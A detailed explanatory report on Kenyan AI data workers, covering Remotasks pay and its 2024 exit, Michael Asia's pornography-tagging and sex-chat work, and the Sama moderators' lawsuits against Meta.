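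The number of workers is only part of the explanation, because the amount of work also changed. Engineers told Dzieza that a new model may need thousands of annotators for some months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists. By the end of 2022, Joe's students often found their queues empty, and Remotasks closed the Nairobi courses. Colleagues abroad told Joe that tasks were going to India, Nepal and the Philippines.

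Scale's explanations of its pay rates are hard to reconcile. In 2022 its head of operations, Matt Park, told MIT Technology Review that pay depended on the project and not on geography. A year later a spokesperson, Anna Franko, told Dzieza that the company's economists considered the regional cost of living, along with the project and the skills it required. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because American annotators on Remotasks generally earned 10 to 25 dollars an hour while Kenyans earned 1 to 3.

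The company also told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. When work is paid by the task, that depends on which hours the company counts. A task that pays well for the twenty minutes it takes may pay badly once the worker includes the time spent taking the unpaid course, reading the 43 pages of instructions, waiting for the next task and doing tasks that a reviewer rejected.

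When Scale cut rates on a project in North Africa by more than a third, a group of annotators objected. According to eight of them and screenshots they showed MIT Technology Review, the company threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". Park said the company had brought the project's rates into line with similar work. Kenyan workers used the same platform and could lose their accounts in the same way.

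### Rejected work and closed accounts

In Kanyugi's clearest example of a rejection, a client promised him £10 for a series of photos or videos of smiling children at play, then told him that one was "no good" and paid nothing for the series. Arets gives the number of images as 12 in one place and 10 in another. Arets also does not name the platform, though Kanyugi was describing his time on Remotasks.

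Even very careful workers lose pay under a rule like this. Kinyua says that platforms demand an accuracy of at least 98% from Kenyans. If a client pays for each good image separately, a worker with that accuracy receives 98% of the money on average. If the client pays only when all 12 images are good, the worker's chance of being paid for a series is 0.98 to the 12th power, or about 78%. At an accuracy of 95%, the chance falls to 54%. It is lower still for longer series. These figures assume that one mistake does not make another more likely.

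Kanyugi does not say whether the client kept the other pictures, which it had not paid for. He came to think that the job had also violated the children's privacy, though he had not noticed this at the time.

Workers can go unpaid for time they spend on faulty data supplied by the client. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) quotes a platform's instructions for labelling lidar scans, which are three-dimensional maps that a vehicle makes with a laser. In some scans, the points that belong to stationary objects slide around, and the client cannot use them. The instructions told workers to check the whole scan for this fault before they began, and warned that they would not be paid for a faulty scan. The study does not identify the platform, so it may not be Remotasks.

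A worker whose work is rejected loses the pay for one task or series, but a worker who loses an account can lose all the earnings in it. Kanyugi told CBS News that Remotasks would close an account on the eve of payday and accuse its owner of breaking a rule. Because payment came once a week, a worker locked out on a Wednesday could lose the whole week's earnings. Kinyua says she lost an account before her daughter's birthday for breaking guidelines she had never heard of, and that nobody answered her emails. She does not name the platform in that story. The DLA has also shared screenshots in which workers received nothing for about 20 hours of work.

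Scale told CBS that it paid for any work done "in line with our community guidelines". This does not really address Kanyugi's complaint that the company discovers violations just before it has to pay. The company writes the guidelines, decides whether a worker has broken them, and keeps the money if so.

Some workers did break the rules. Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by pretending to be in Malaysia. Another Kenyan told Dzieza that after Remotasks suspended his account for reasons he never learned, he ran several accounts in several countries. He also said that ChatGPT let him finish 10-dollar tasks in minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", where someone with a Kenyan phone number offered verified accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines for Outlier, another Scale platform. Nothing indicated that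 Remotasks was connected to the group.

Scale has good reason to stop this. Clients paying for human judgement do not want answers from ChatGPT, and those asking for American English may get poor data from someone who falsely claims to be in the United States. But the trade exists largely because the same work pays so much more elsewhere. A good reason to close an account is also not necessarily a good reason to keep money its owner earned honestly. Dzieza lost his account and about $1.50, presumably because he had disguised his location to see what workers in other countries saw. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the closures in Kenya were justified.

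### How Remotasks left Kenya

Some workers lost access to their Remotasks earnings in December 2023, three months before the platform closed. AirTM, the service that paid them, emailed to say that it was investigating money from Remotasks, and they could no longer withdraw it. AirTM later froze their accounts over claims that they had obtained the money improperly, and returned it to Remotasks. This account comes from *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* by Okinyi (2024), who had worked on the platform himself and recorded interviews with others. One man could not pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another had no money for his sick child's medical bills. Okinyi does not say how many people lost money this way or how much they lost.

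Remotasks then announced by email that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". Okinyi dates the closure of the accounts to 9 March. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024) reports that some users had received the email the week before. Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024) reports that many others were sharing it only on the evening of 12 March. By then, Kenyan visitors to the website were getting the message "Sorry, you have been blocked". Some workers therefore had a few days' warning at most, and others may have had none.

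In the same email, Remotasks told workers that it had removed them from their projects and that they would be paid, but some feared they would not be. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes a user who complained on X that a side hustle had gone, "with my $45 balance".

CBS notes that the closure came as workers were starting to complain in public. The timing looks like retaliation, but the complaints in Kenya can hardly be the only reason, because Computerworld's *Scale cuts off subsidiary's remote workers in several countries* (2024) reported that Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month. Joe had expected something like this since the courses closed. He pointed out that such companies have no infrastructure in the country and can easily move to wherever their costs are lower.

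In 2025 Scale acknowledged to AFP that it had reduced its operations in Kenya, but insisted that it had paid for all completed tasks. It said it had closed labellers' accounts because they had broken its rules. That explanation does not fit the email, in which the company gave the workers' location as the reason and did not accuse them of anything. It may explain why Scale closed other accounts earlier, or why AirTM sent earnings back.

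Whether Scale paid everyone is harder to establish. The workers say it did not, and only Scale's payment records could settle the matter, but those may be unreliable. When Scale closed Remotasks Plus in 2021, many Venezuelans said they never got their final pay, while Park said the company's records showed nothing outstanding. One worker gave MIT Technology Review screenshots of an eight-month dispute over her pay, which customer service had marked as resolved even though she had never received the money.

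The DLA was considering legal action against Remotasks in October 2025. Any worker who wanted to sue would first have had to find out who owned the platform. Most of the annotators Dzieza spoke to, including Joe, did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale, and in 2023 neither company's website mentioned the other. Scale told Dzieza that it used a separate name to protect its clients' confidentiality.

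### Working for a client without a name

Clients ask for secrecy because labelling instructions can reveal what they are building, and thousands of workers cannot all be relied on to keep a secret. Workers therefore see code names such as Pillbox Bratwurst and have to guess who the client is. Victor found that the instructions for one of his tasks, which paid about $3 an hour, were almost the same as OpenAI's, so he had probably been training ChatGPT.

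Kenyans who label video for Chinese AI companies have even less information about what their work is for. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), a Rest of World report, describes a worker named Ken at 3 a.m. in Nairobi. He watches waves break on a beach and a woman stretch into a yoga pose, and plays each clip several times to decide whether it is in slow motion. Workers like him get their tasks from informal supervisors. The report documents how the work is organized, but a worker cannot tell from the clips which model they will train. A company building a video generator would want such labels because its model has to learn how fast waves normally move, but a company that sorts sports footage would want them too. Unless whoever hands out the work identifies the model, any connection to a particular one is an inference.

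The stakes are higher when the unnamed client may be an army. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) is an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism into Appen, an Australian company that says it has a million gig workers. The reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020, mostly for language data. One $145,000 contract was for work connected with the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. Two others mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of transcribed Somali telephone conversations for building speech recognition systems. The other was for Air Force research on analysing speech and audio for military purposes.

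Former managers at Appen told the reporters about the link to Kenya. One of them, whom the reporters call Will, said that sanctions made it too difficult to pay people in Somalia, so the company looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. The reporters also found Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali recordings for Appen between 2015 and 2018 while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya. He thought the pay was good at the time. The recordings were short and unconnected. One was of someone in a market, and another was of someone saying that the city was not safe. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for.

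Ismail's transcripts may have gone to the US military, which has fought in Somalia since at least 2007, but the reporters say they do not know. They had no document connecting his projects to a defence contract. They also could not find out whether the Air Force used Appen's data to process what the planes intercepted, to test a new system or to train the crew. Appen did not respond to their questions, and one US military unit answered a freedom of information request with 720 entirely blacked-out pages.

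The headline is stronger than this evidence supports, and some readers went further. Three days later, Kauffman (2026) wrote in *Done Data Work?* that countless workers, many of them in Kenya, had unknowingly worked for the US military and contributed to systems used to surveil Palestine and Venezuela. The investigation does show that Rivet Joint planes flew near both places and that Appen data went to a Rivet Joint project, but it does not show that any Kenyan's work was used on the planes.

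The same uncertainty applies to Remotasks. In 2022, while Kenyans were labelling data on the platform, the US Defense Department selected Scale as one of several suppliers under an agreement worth up to $249 million. No evidence shows that the Kenyans worked on military projects, and Scale has advertised some jobs for people with security clearance, which suggests it keeps at least part of its military work off the open platform. But a labeller in Nairobi who objected to military work had no way to avoid it.

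Kinyua told the Bureau's reporters that companies should disclose who the work is for and what it is meant to do. Otherwise, she said, you may discover too late that a project has put other people in danger and "continue blaming yourself". A platform could meet part of this demand by stating whether a task is for military use, without naming the client. It would still need the client's cooperation, because its own staff may not know. Will usually understood the technical aim of his projects, but not always why the client wanted the data. On one project he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers.

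## Labelling pornography and writing as sex chatbots

Michael Geoffrey Asia, the DLA's secretary general, did two jobs for clients he could not identify. In one he tagged pornographic videos, and in the other he wrote sexual messages to strangers under invented names. *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025) describes the messaging job, drawing on his memories and on interviews with seven colleagues. He talked about the tagging job in 404 Media's *What It's Like to Be a Data Labeler Training AI*, the recorded interview that Koebler's article draws on.

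Asia had trained to plan air cargo routes but found no work in aviation. When his child developed lymphatic cancer, he borrowed about $17,000 for the treatment, according to Koebler. Sama paid him about $240 a month before tax, so he owed nearly six years' gross pay. He belonged to a group of six friends, "the Brotherhood", who each had to find three job openings a week. He found the pornography job through this search and heard about the chat work from colleagues at Sama.

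### Tagging pornography

Asia's task was to watch a video and put 12 to 15 search tags on every frame, by which he meant every second. He had to imagine what anyone in the world might type to find that scene. If he tagged every second, a ten-minute video would need at least 7,200 tags, so he could probably copy tags from one second to the next. He says he did this for eight hours a day for eight months.

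His instructions came in emails from an address that did not accept replies. Each email linked to one of three websites, and the site changed from one session to the next. He never learned who had sent him the work, and he lost access to his account when it was finished.

He thinks the tags were meant to help viewers find videos, but calls this his own assessment. If he is right, the client may have put them straight into a website's search index without training any AI, or used them to train software that tags videos automatically. Koebler describes the client as an AI data labelling company, but Asia could not identify it in the interview.

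Asia also recalls sexual material involving a 13-year-old, which has never left his mind. He says he could not report it because he did not know whom to tell, and he blames the NDA for keeping workers quiet. A court would be very unlikely to enforce an NDA against someone who reported child abuse to the police, but a worker who has never had a human manager may have nobody to tell him that.

### An evening as a chat operator

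For the chat work, Asia signed up with New Media Services, an Australian company. Applicants had to type at least 40 words a minute and accept an NDA before they could continue.

Asia's dashboard gave him three to five fictional people to play at a time. One might be a 24-year-old student in California and another a 30-year-old gay man in Florida. When a customer wrote, Asia read through the conversation to learn what his character had already said, and sometimes the character's sex or race. Other operators played the same characters on other shifts, so he might take over a romance that a stranger had begun days earlier. A code next to each message identified its author to the company.

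He then had a minute or two to reply, and the system would not send a message that was too short. He could not skip a conversation, however uncomfortable it made him, and he could lose his account for giving out his real name or phone number. The company also tracked how many messages he sent and how well he kept customers engaged. Operators who fell behind could get a warning, get less work, or lose the job.

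Asia earned five cents a message. If he sent one every minute or two and always had a customer waiting, he would have made $1.50 to $3 an hour. He worked from four to nine in the evening, so he would have earned $165 to $330 for 22 shifts a month. At best, five hours of chatting could pay more than a full day at Sama.

Other investigations support this description of the trade. For *‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’* (2023), a joint investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and VICE World News, a reporter worked undercover for Texting Factory, one of the platforms Asia lists having worked on. The reporter sent 130 messages and earned €7.85, or six cents each. Customers paid more than a dollar per message, so the operator received about a twentieth of the price or less. Texting Factory required at least 75 characters per message and preferred more than 150. Every message had to end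 with a question so that the customer would pay to answer it. At 40 words a minute, 150 characters take about 45 seconds to type, so an operator with a two-minute limit has little more than a minute to read the history and think of a reply.

In Nigeria, recruits could earn up to 150,000 naira ($355) a month for at least 500 messages a day, according to the BBC's *The fake sex chats fuelled by an elaborate scam*. That is two to three cents a message, depending on how many days they worked. Dozens of people took turns playing the same woman around the clock.

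### What the customers believed

Accounts of Asia's work disagree about what his customers thought they were talking to. The Data Workers' Inquiry introduces the essay on its home page with the words "When users think they are talking to a machine". Wilkins, in *AI “Companion Bots” Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, also reports that customers falsely believed they were talking to an AI chatbot. But in the summary published with the essay, Asia writes that customers "believe they're forming genuine connections".

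In the essay itself, he is unsure what his customers thought they had bought. Some asked whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. He began to wonder whether they had bought an AI girlfriend and he was a human pretending to be the machine. The questions are better evidence that these customers wanted a person, since someone who had knowingly bought a chatbot would not need to check whether it was one.

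The other investigations also suggest that customers expected to be talking to a person. Most of the men on the Texting Factory sites appeared to believe they were writing to real women, and they often asked to meet. An 83-year-old threatened to stop writing unless "Julie", a character the undercover reporter was playing, phoned him. The Nigerian operators used a map tool to place their characters within 50 kilometres of each customer, which would make little sense if the customer thought he was talking to software.

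Some of Asia's customers may still have come from an AI companion app. People do sometimes stand in for chatbots, and the Data Workers' Inquiry has published a comic by workers in France who did this for Scale AI. But Asia's work more likely involved an older deception, in which a customer pays to talk to a woman who does not exist.

Texting Factory tells its operators to assume that customers know the characters are fictitious, because customers have clicked through a disclaimer. Meteor Interactive, the Dutch owner of the sites the BBC investigated, says its terms make clear that some profiles are fictional and that meetings are not possible.

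The terms may help the companies in a dispute, but operators worked hard to make customers believe the characters were real. Texting Factory told operators never to reveal that they were paid to chat. If a customer asked whether they were real, they were to answer only that they were "here to chat" and could not meet. When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism posed as a customer on one of the sex-chat sites and asked the same question, it received a promise that the character was real. One man wrote online that he had spent more than $400 on Meteor Interactive's sites and blamed himself for not reading the fine print.

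OnlyFans subscribers pay for explicit material and conversation from real performers, but someone else may write the performers' messages. Vallance, in *‘Icky and heartbreaking’*, interviewed a woman in the Philippines who did this for less than $2 an hour. Kenyans do it too, according to Ponder's *Meet the Kenyan Chatters Powering $7B OnlyFans industry*, a listing for a November 2026 investigation by the outlet Africa Uncensored.

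### What the operators knew

Asia says that the company deceived him as well. New Media Services advertised for a "text chat operator" to provide "interactive and creative communication" and a personalized experience. He learned only later that he would have to pose as people the company had made up and write sexual messages. In *Chat Support* (2025), an advertisement for workers in the Philippines, New Media Services was still using similar language. It asked for a typing speed of 45 words a minute and someone who "confidently engages in conversations of any nature", but did not mention sex. An applicant who did not already know the trade, such as someone looking for a first office job, might not understand the phrase.

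Recruiters in Nigeria described the work as "digital marketing jobs" or "chat moderator roles". Workers hired in Kenya told openDemocracy that the outsourcing firm Teleperformance similarly recruited people to the country as receptionists or customer service staff, then made them moderate extreme TikTok content. Teleperformance denied this and said it clearly briefs employees on the job throughout the hiring process.

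Some sex-chat companies hide the sexual content from applicants, but Asia reproduces a Texting Factory form on which applicants had to agree to deal with adult material. Applicants still cannot learn from such a form which sites the messages will appear on or what happens to them afterwards, and Asia never found out either.

He also did not know whom the company was working for. He names six dating services his customers might have come from, including Tinder and Grindr, but only because the content and tone seemed similar, which is not evidence that any of them was involved. It is also unclear who owns the chat companies. Texting Factory claimed to belong to a company in Samoa that does not appear in the country's official register, while payments to two sites linked to it went to a firm in the Netherlands. None of the companies in the Bureau's investigation answered its questions, and Asia's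 essay does not include a reply from New Media Services.

### Whether the messages trained a chatbot

Asia suspects that his messages helped train the AI companions that would replace him. He reasons that the company must have kept them, because it paid per message, sometimes two weeks later, and could trace who had broken the rules. He has also noticed that some chat sites now send instant automated replies, and he asks where the bots learned them.

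He is almost certainly right that the company stored the messages. But any firm that pays by the message has to keep records, whether or not it plans to build a chatbot.

A developer could use the records to train a model to imitate the operators' replies, giving more weight to replies that persuaded the customer to write again. Texting Factory already scored its operators on how well they kept customers writing. A contract, a dataset or testimony from someone inside the company could show whether anybody trained a model this way, but Asia has none of these. In the essay, he demands that companies disclose any connections between chat services, dating platforms and AI companions.

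He also suspected that another system stood between him and the customer, because he could enter a conversation halfway through without the customer noticing. Dating Pro, which makes software for dating sites, advertises a system of this kind, called "Companion System", that uses chat operators and AI to respond to new members immediately. A company that uses both has an obvious reason to train the AI on the operators' messages. However, nothing connects Dating Pro to New Media Services.

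The platform also occasionally tested operators to make sure they were not bots. During one test, Asia argued that he was a real woman, when he only had to prove that he was human. He tells the story to show how far he had lost himself in the characters. The tests do not show whether the company was collecting human writing to train a chatbot, because a company that sells conversation with humans would also want them.

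Later accounts have tended to drop Asia's doubts. Muldowney and Bender (2025) first write in *Report Reveals the Devastating Cost of AI Intimacy* that his work was "likely used" to train bots, but by the end they describe him as having to appear as an automated partner. In its opening paragraph, 404 Media calls him the human labour behind AI sex bots. Asia certainly wrote as invented people, but whether he had a part in any AI product is still a guess.

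### What Asia says the work did to him

By his own account, Asia worked at least 18 hours a day. He worked at Sama during the day, chatted in the evening and labelled pornography at night until three or four in the morning. In Koebler's article, he tagged pornography first and chatted afterwards. The hours in the interview also leave only six or seven for pornography, not eight. People often misremember such details after a period of exhaustion, and either version left him very little time to sleep.

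He still has insomnia, and when Koebler met him in January 2026 he had not slept for about three days. He says that after months of watching pornography he felt nothing when he saw a naked person and could not have sex with his wife. He also reports post-traumatic stress and spent six months in therapy. In the essay he describes withdrawing from his family and feeling guilty when he told his wife he loved her, because he had been typing the same words to strangers. He also felt like a fraud at his church, where he helped run services.

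There is no good reason to doubt that Asia suffered in these ways, but the causes are hard to separate. His child had cancer, he was deeply in debt and he was working most of the night, any of which could damage sleep and a marriage. The loss of sexual feeling seems more closely tied to the pornography, though exhaustion can also cause it. The lawsuits over Facebook moderation at Sama draw on clinical diagnoses of many workers, whereas Asia's account is one man's testimony about two jobs he did at the same time.

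Two of the colleagues Asia interviewed described similar damage. One said the work had harmed her religious ministry, and the other said his partner had left him and taken their two-year-old son. Asia does not report whether any of the seven coped well. An operator in the Philippines, whom the Bureau calls Althea, said she got used to customers' explicit pictures within a day or two. She may have been more resilient, or in an early stage of the numbness that Asia came to fear.

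### Silence and counselling

Asia told his wife he was repairing computer servers. He believed the NDA forbade him from telling her about the fake identities, the sexual messages or their effect on him. He was also sure she would think he was insane if he said his job was flirting with strangers. Without the NDA, he might still have kept quiet out of shame, but he could have chosen whether to tell her.

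Texting Factory's training materials warn that operators who reveal the job to a customer break their confidentiality agreement, so the agreement also keeps customers from learning what they are really buying.

Asia received therapy from a cancer support centre in Nairobi, which offered it to him as the parent of a sick child, and he used the sessions to talk about his work as well. When Koebler asked Asia whether any employer had provided support, he first said no, then recalled counsellors who knew so little about the work that he felt he was counselling them. Kinyua told Kalia that platforms claim to provide mental health practitioners but usually offer "wellness coaches", and that moderators are not supposed to tell these coaches about the content.

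The DLA wants companies to provide proper mental health care for people who work with graphic material. Asia would also have counsellors label such material as part of their training. This would teach them what the job is like, but it could expose them to the same harm. Therapists treat soldiers without having fought in a war, and a counsellor could learn a lot about labelling by reading the instructions and targets and talking to a worker who is allowed to speak freely.

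The association wants an end to harsh NDAs. Asia says that workers should help draft these agreements, and that no agreement should stop them from speaking about violations of their rights. A company could accept much of this and still protect its products, for instance by stating in the NDA that workers may talk to a doctor, a therapist, a lawyer or their spouse. Sex-chat companies have more reason to resist if workers also want to tell the public how the chats work. Asia could not have asked whoever sent him the pornography for counselling or a fairer NDA, because he had no address to reply to.

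## Facebook moderators at Sama, their union and their lawsuits

The moderators in Sama's Nairobi office learned during training that they would be working for Facebook, so unlike Asia, they knew whom to sue. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, filed a lawsuit in May 2022, almost three years before workers launched the DLA. About 185 of his former colleagues sued in 2023. Meta has spent much of the time since then arguing that a Kenyan court has no jurisdiction over it.

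### How Motaung lost his job

Motaung signed a contract with Sama on 27 February 2019 for 60,000 shillings a month. Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content, according to legal filings summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, who was living in Ethiopia, gives a similar account in a sworn statement that the labour court sets out in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). She applied to be an Amharic-speaking call centre agent and thought it odd when the interviewers asked what offended her on social media. Her offer letter called the job "Content Moderator". She did not know what that meant, but flew to Nairobi four days later.

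Motaung's work included reviewing content that showed beheadings and child abuse, Igunza and Sippy report in *Meta loses bid to block Kenya court case*. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. According to TIME's *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya*, he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organize in 2019, and Sama dismissed him.

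Motaung says he lost his job because he was forming a union. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing his colleagues, and accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk". No court has yet heard witnesses on this. Both accounts could be partly true, since an organizer may put heavy pressure on reluctant colleagues, and real coercion would be a fair reason to dismiss someone. But the remark about Meta has little to do with bullying and suggests that Sama also feared losing its client. Kenya's constitution protects the right to form a union even when a client dislikes it.

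Reports of the moderators' pay range from $1.50 to $2.20 an hour. An AP report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives 60,000 shillings a month as $414, or about $2.40 an hour before tax for a 40-hour week. The lower figures may be take-home pay. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended the company's wages by saying that much higher pay would "distort local labor markets". The moderators say their counterparts in Europe and the United States receive $18 to $20 an hour. Janah's argument may explain why Sama did not pay those rates in Nairobi, but Sama could have doubled its wages and still paid about a quarter as much.

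### Sama's contract with OpenAI

Sama had other clients for this kind of work besides Facebook. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes people who moderated content for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT. The ChatGPT work began in late 2021, when OpenAI hired Sama to label passages of text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train software to recognize such text and keep it out of the chatbot's answers.

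In January 2023, Perrigo reported in TIME that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered team leaders, quality checks and office costs. By Sama's figures, a labeller took home at most 30% of what OpenAI paid.

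Workers told TIME that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

### Sama's exit and the moderators' union

On 10 January 2023 Sama told its Facebook moderators at a meeting that it would stop moderating content. Lemma says managers there told them that Meta had refused to renew the contract. But in the letter she received afterwards, Sama wrote that it had itself decided not to renew and would concentrate on computer vision, which means labelling pictures and video. About 260 moderators were to lose their jobs, and they believed the real reason was Motaung's lawsuit.

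In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and OpenAI formed the African Content Moderators Union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mathenge, one of its founders and a former team leader at Sama, says in *Data Workers Organizing* that conditions at Sama led them to form the union. He wanted an umbrella body for moderators and other technology workers across Africa.

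It is unclear whether the Registrar of Trade Unions has ever registered the union. Mathenge does not mention registration, and journalists call it a union whether or not it is registered. Registration would not have helped much at Sama, because the moderators there already had their redundancy letters by May 2023, and the union would soon have lost any majority it needed to make the company negotiate. It has had to rely on publicity and its members' lawsuits.

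### Whether a Kenyan court can try Meta

Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, on behalf of himself and other moderators. He alleged forced labour, human trafficking, union busting, irregular pay and inadequate mental health care. He asked for compensation, for moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees, and for an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing" and argued that Motaung had no right to bring the case because he was a foreigner living outside Kenya.

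In June 2022, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him (Nothias 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*).

Meta asked the court to remove it from the case before any trial. Its lawyers argued that both Meta companies were foreign and neither was based in Kenya or did business there. They said Kenya's constitution has no force abroad and so does not bind a foreign company. They also objected to how Motaung had delivered the court papers. A Kenyan court gains power over a foreign defendant only after it allows the claimant to deliver the papers abroad and the defendant receives them. Motaung had not asked for permission and had given the papers to a law firm in Nairobi. Lastly, they said Meta had never employed him, since his contract was with Sama.

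Motaung's lawyers replied that Meta earns advertising revenue in Kenya and pays tax there. They said the case did not require applying the constitution abroad, because everything he complained of had happened in an office on Mombasa Road in Nairobi. They also described Sama as Meta's agent, because Meta supplied the moderators' tools and supervised their work. A Kenyan judge had accepted a similar argument in 2021, when he refused to remove Uber's foreign companies from a case against its Kenyan subsidiary.

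In *Daniel Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited* (2023), decided on 6 February, Judge Jacob Gakeri wrote that the court was "not satisfied that it has assumed jurisdiction" over the two Meta companies, although news reports said he had ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya. He thought Motaung had to prove that the companies did business in Kenya, which by law would require them to register and keep a local office. Motaung had mostly submitted printouts from the internet, and Gakeri did not think they proved that the companies did business there.

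But Gakeri also refused to remove Meta from the case. He thought it would be unfair to let the company go before anyone had presented evidence about its dealings with Sama, and he gave Motaung another chance to deliver the papers correctly. Nothias writes that the judge was persuaded partly by Meta's extensive business in Kenya, but the passage quoted in support comes from Gakeri's summary of Motaung's arguments, not from the judge's findings.

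Gakeri's test favours companies that never register in Kenya. If a claimant has to point to a registered office to prove that a foreign company does business there, the company can serve millions of Kenyans from California and still count as absent. Motaung's lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, made this point on appeal. She cited an Australian case in which judges found that the American games company Valve was doing business in Australia because it had many online customers there.

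In January 2024 Gakeri allowed Motaung to send the papers to Meta in the United States and Ireland, and by email. Meta then had 21 days to respond, according to Mwananchi's *Meta loses bid to get out of rights violations case*.

By then Meta had appealed. Its lawyers argued that once Gakeri found that he did not yet have jurisdiction, he should have thrown out the claim against Meta. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023), the Court of Appeal refused to pause the case while the appeal was pending. The judges distinguished between the objection that a court has no power to hear a certain kind of dispute and the objection that a defendant is foreign. Nobody denied that this was a labour dispute, which a labour court can hear. Whether the court had jurisdiction over Meta depended on facts that a trial would have to establish.

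On 20 September 2024, the same court dismissed Meta's appeals in both moderator cases (*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*). The judges said a trial would have to settle several questions, including whether Meta does business in Kenya through the internet, whether the violations happened there, and whether Meta employed the moderators. They noted that Meta had not supported its request with even a sworn statement.

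Meta therefore could not leave the cases before trial. But the appeal judges chose not to rule on the facts, so Meta can still argue that it is not present in Kenya and that it never employed the moderators, and it could win on either point.

### The case over the 2023 dismissals

In March 2023, 43 moderators led by Kiana Monique Arendse sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm taking over the work in Nairobi. Others joined later, bringing the total to about 185. They said Sama had not consulted them properly and would pay what it owed them only if they signed a promise not to criticize the company. They also accused Meta of telling Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, and some said Majorel had turned them down for that reason.

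In its letters, Sama had offered 15 days' pay for each year of service, an extra month's salary, a flight home for foreign workers and a year of "wellness support". It had also moved the last working day from 28 February to 31 March.

Much of the case depends on whether Meta, as well as Sama, employed the moderators. Redundancy means that a job has ended. If Sama was the only employer, the jobs had ended because Sama had given up moderation. But if Meta was also an employer, the jobs continued under another contractor, and Meta was replacing one group of workers with another. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that Majorel was recruiting moderators while Sama was preparing to dismiss its own.

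Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi temporarily blocked the dismissals on 20 March 2023 and allowed the moderators to deliver the court papers to Meta in the United States. A month later he rejected Meta's objections to the case, writing that it made no difference whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. He was thus much more willing than Gakeri to treat an online company as present in Kenya.

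On 2 June another judge, Byram Ongaya, went further and held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer" and the owner of their work, partly because they used Facebook's software. He kept the dismissals on hold and ordered proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling". He also told the Attorney General and several ministries to review the law on digital work, although none of them had taken part in the case (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*).

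Ongaya's order applied only until the trial. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators* called it a major blow to outsourcing, and it would be one if it stood, because a client would find it much harder to blame its contractor for bad conditions. But even Foxglove (2023), a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, pointed out that the main hearing still had to confirm the ruling. The Court of Appeal has since said that whether Meta employed the moderators is a question for the trial. The business laws bill that the DLA opposed in 2025 could also shield clients from claims like the moderators'.

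In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice. It was supposed to take 21 days but collapsed in October. Mutemi said the companies had been "buying time" and kept asking for extensions. DW (2023) reports that the moderators rejected an offer because it was too low. If so, the companies did more than stall, unless they made the offer expecting the moderators to reject it.

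The moderators then asked the judge to punish Meta for not paying their wages during the case, as the court had ordered. In December Nderi refused, because Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order, Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports. He accepted that the companies had taken steps they thought were lawful.

### Where the two cases stand

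After the Court of Appeal's judgment, a judge declined to suspend the Arendse case, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. Nderi was then due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports that the moderators considered asking the Chief Justice to intervene.

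In April the court refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's claim and told Sama and Meta to respond to it, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Mutemi said the decision meant the case could finally go to full hearings. The moderators were then still waiting for a hearing date, almost four years after Motaung first sued.

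The moderators were still waiting for compensation in mid-November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, was demanding compensation, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing. Sama was being wound up by then, which made it more important for the moderators to establish that Meta was liable too.

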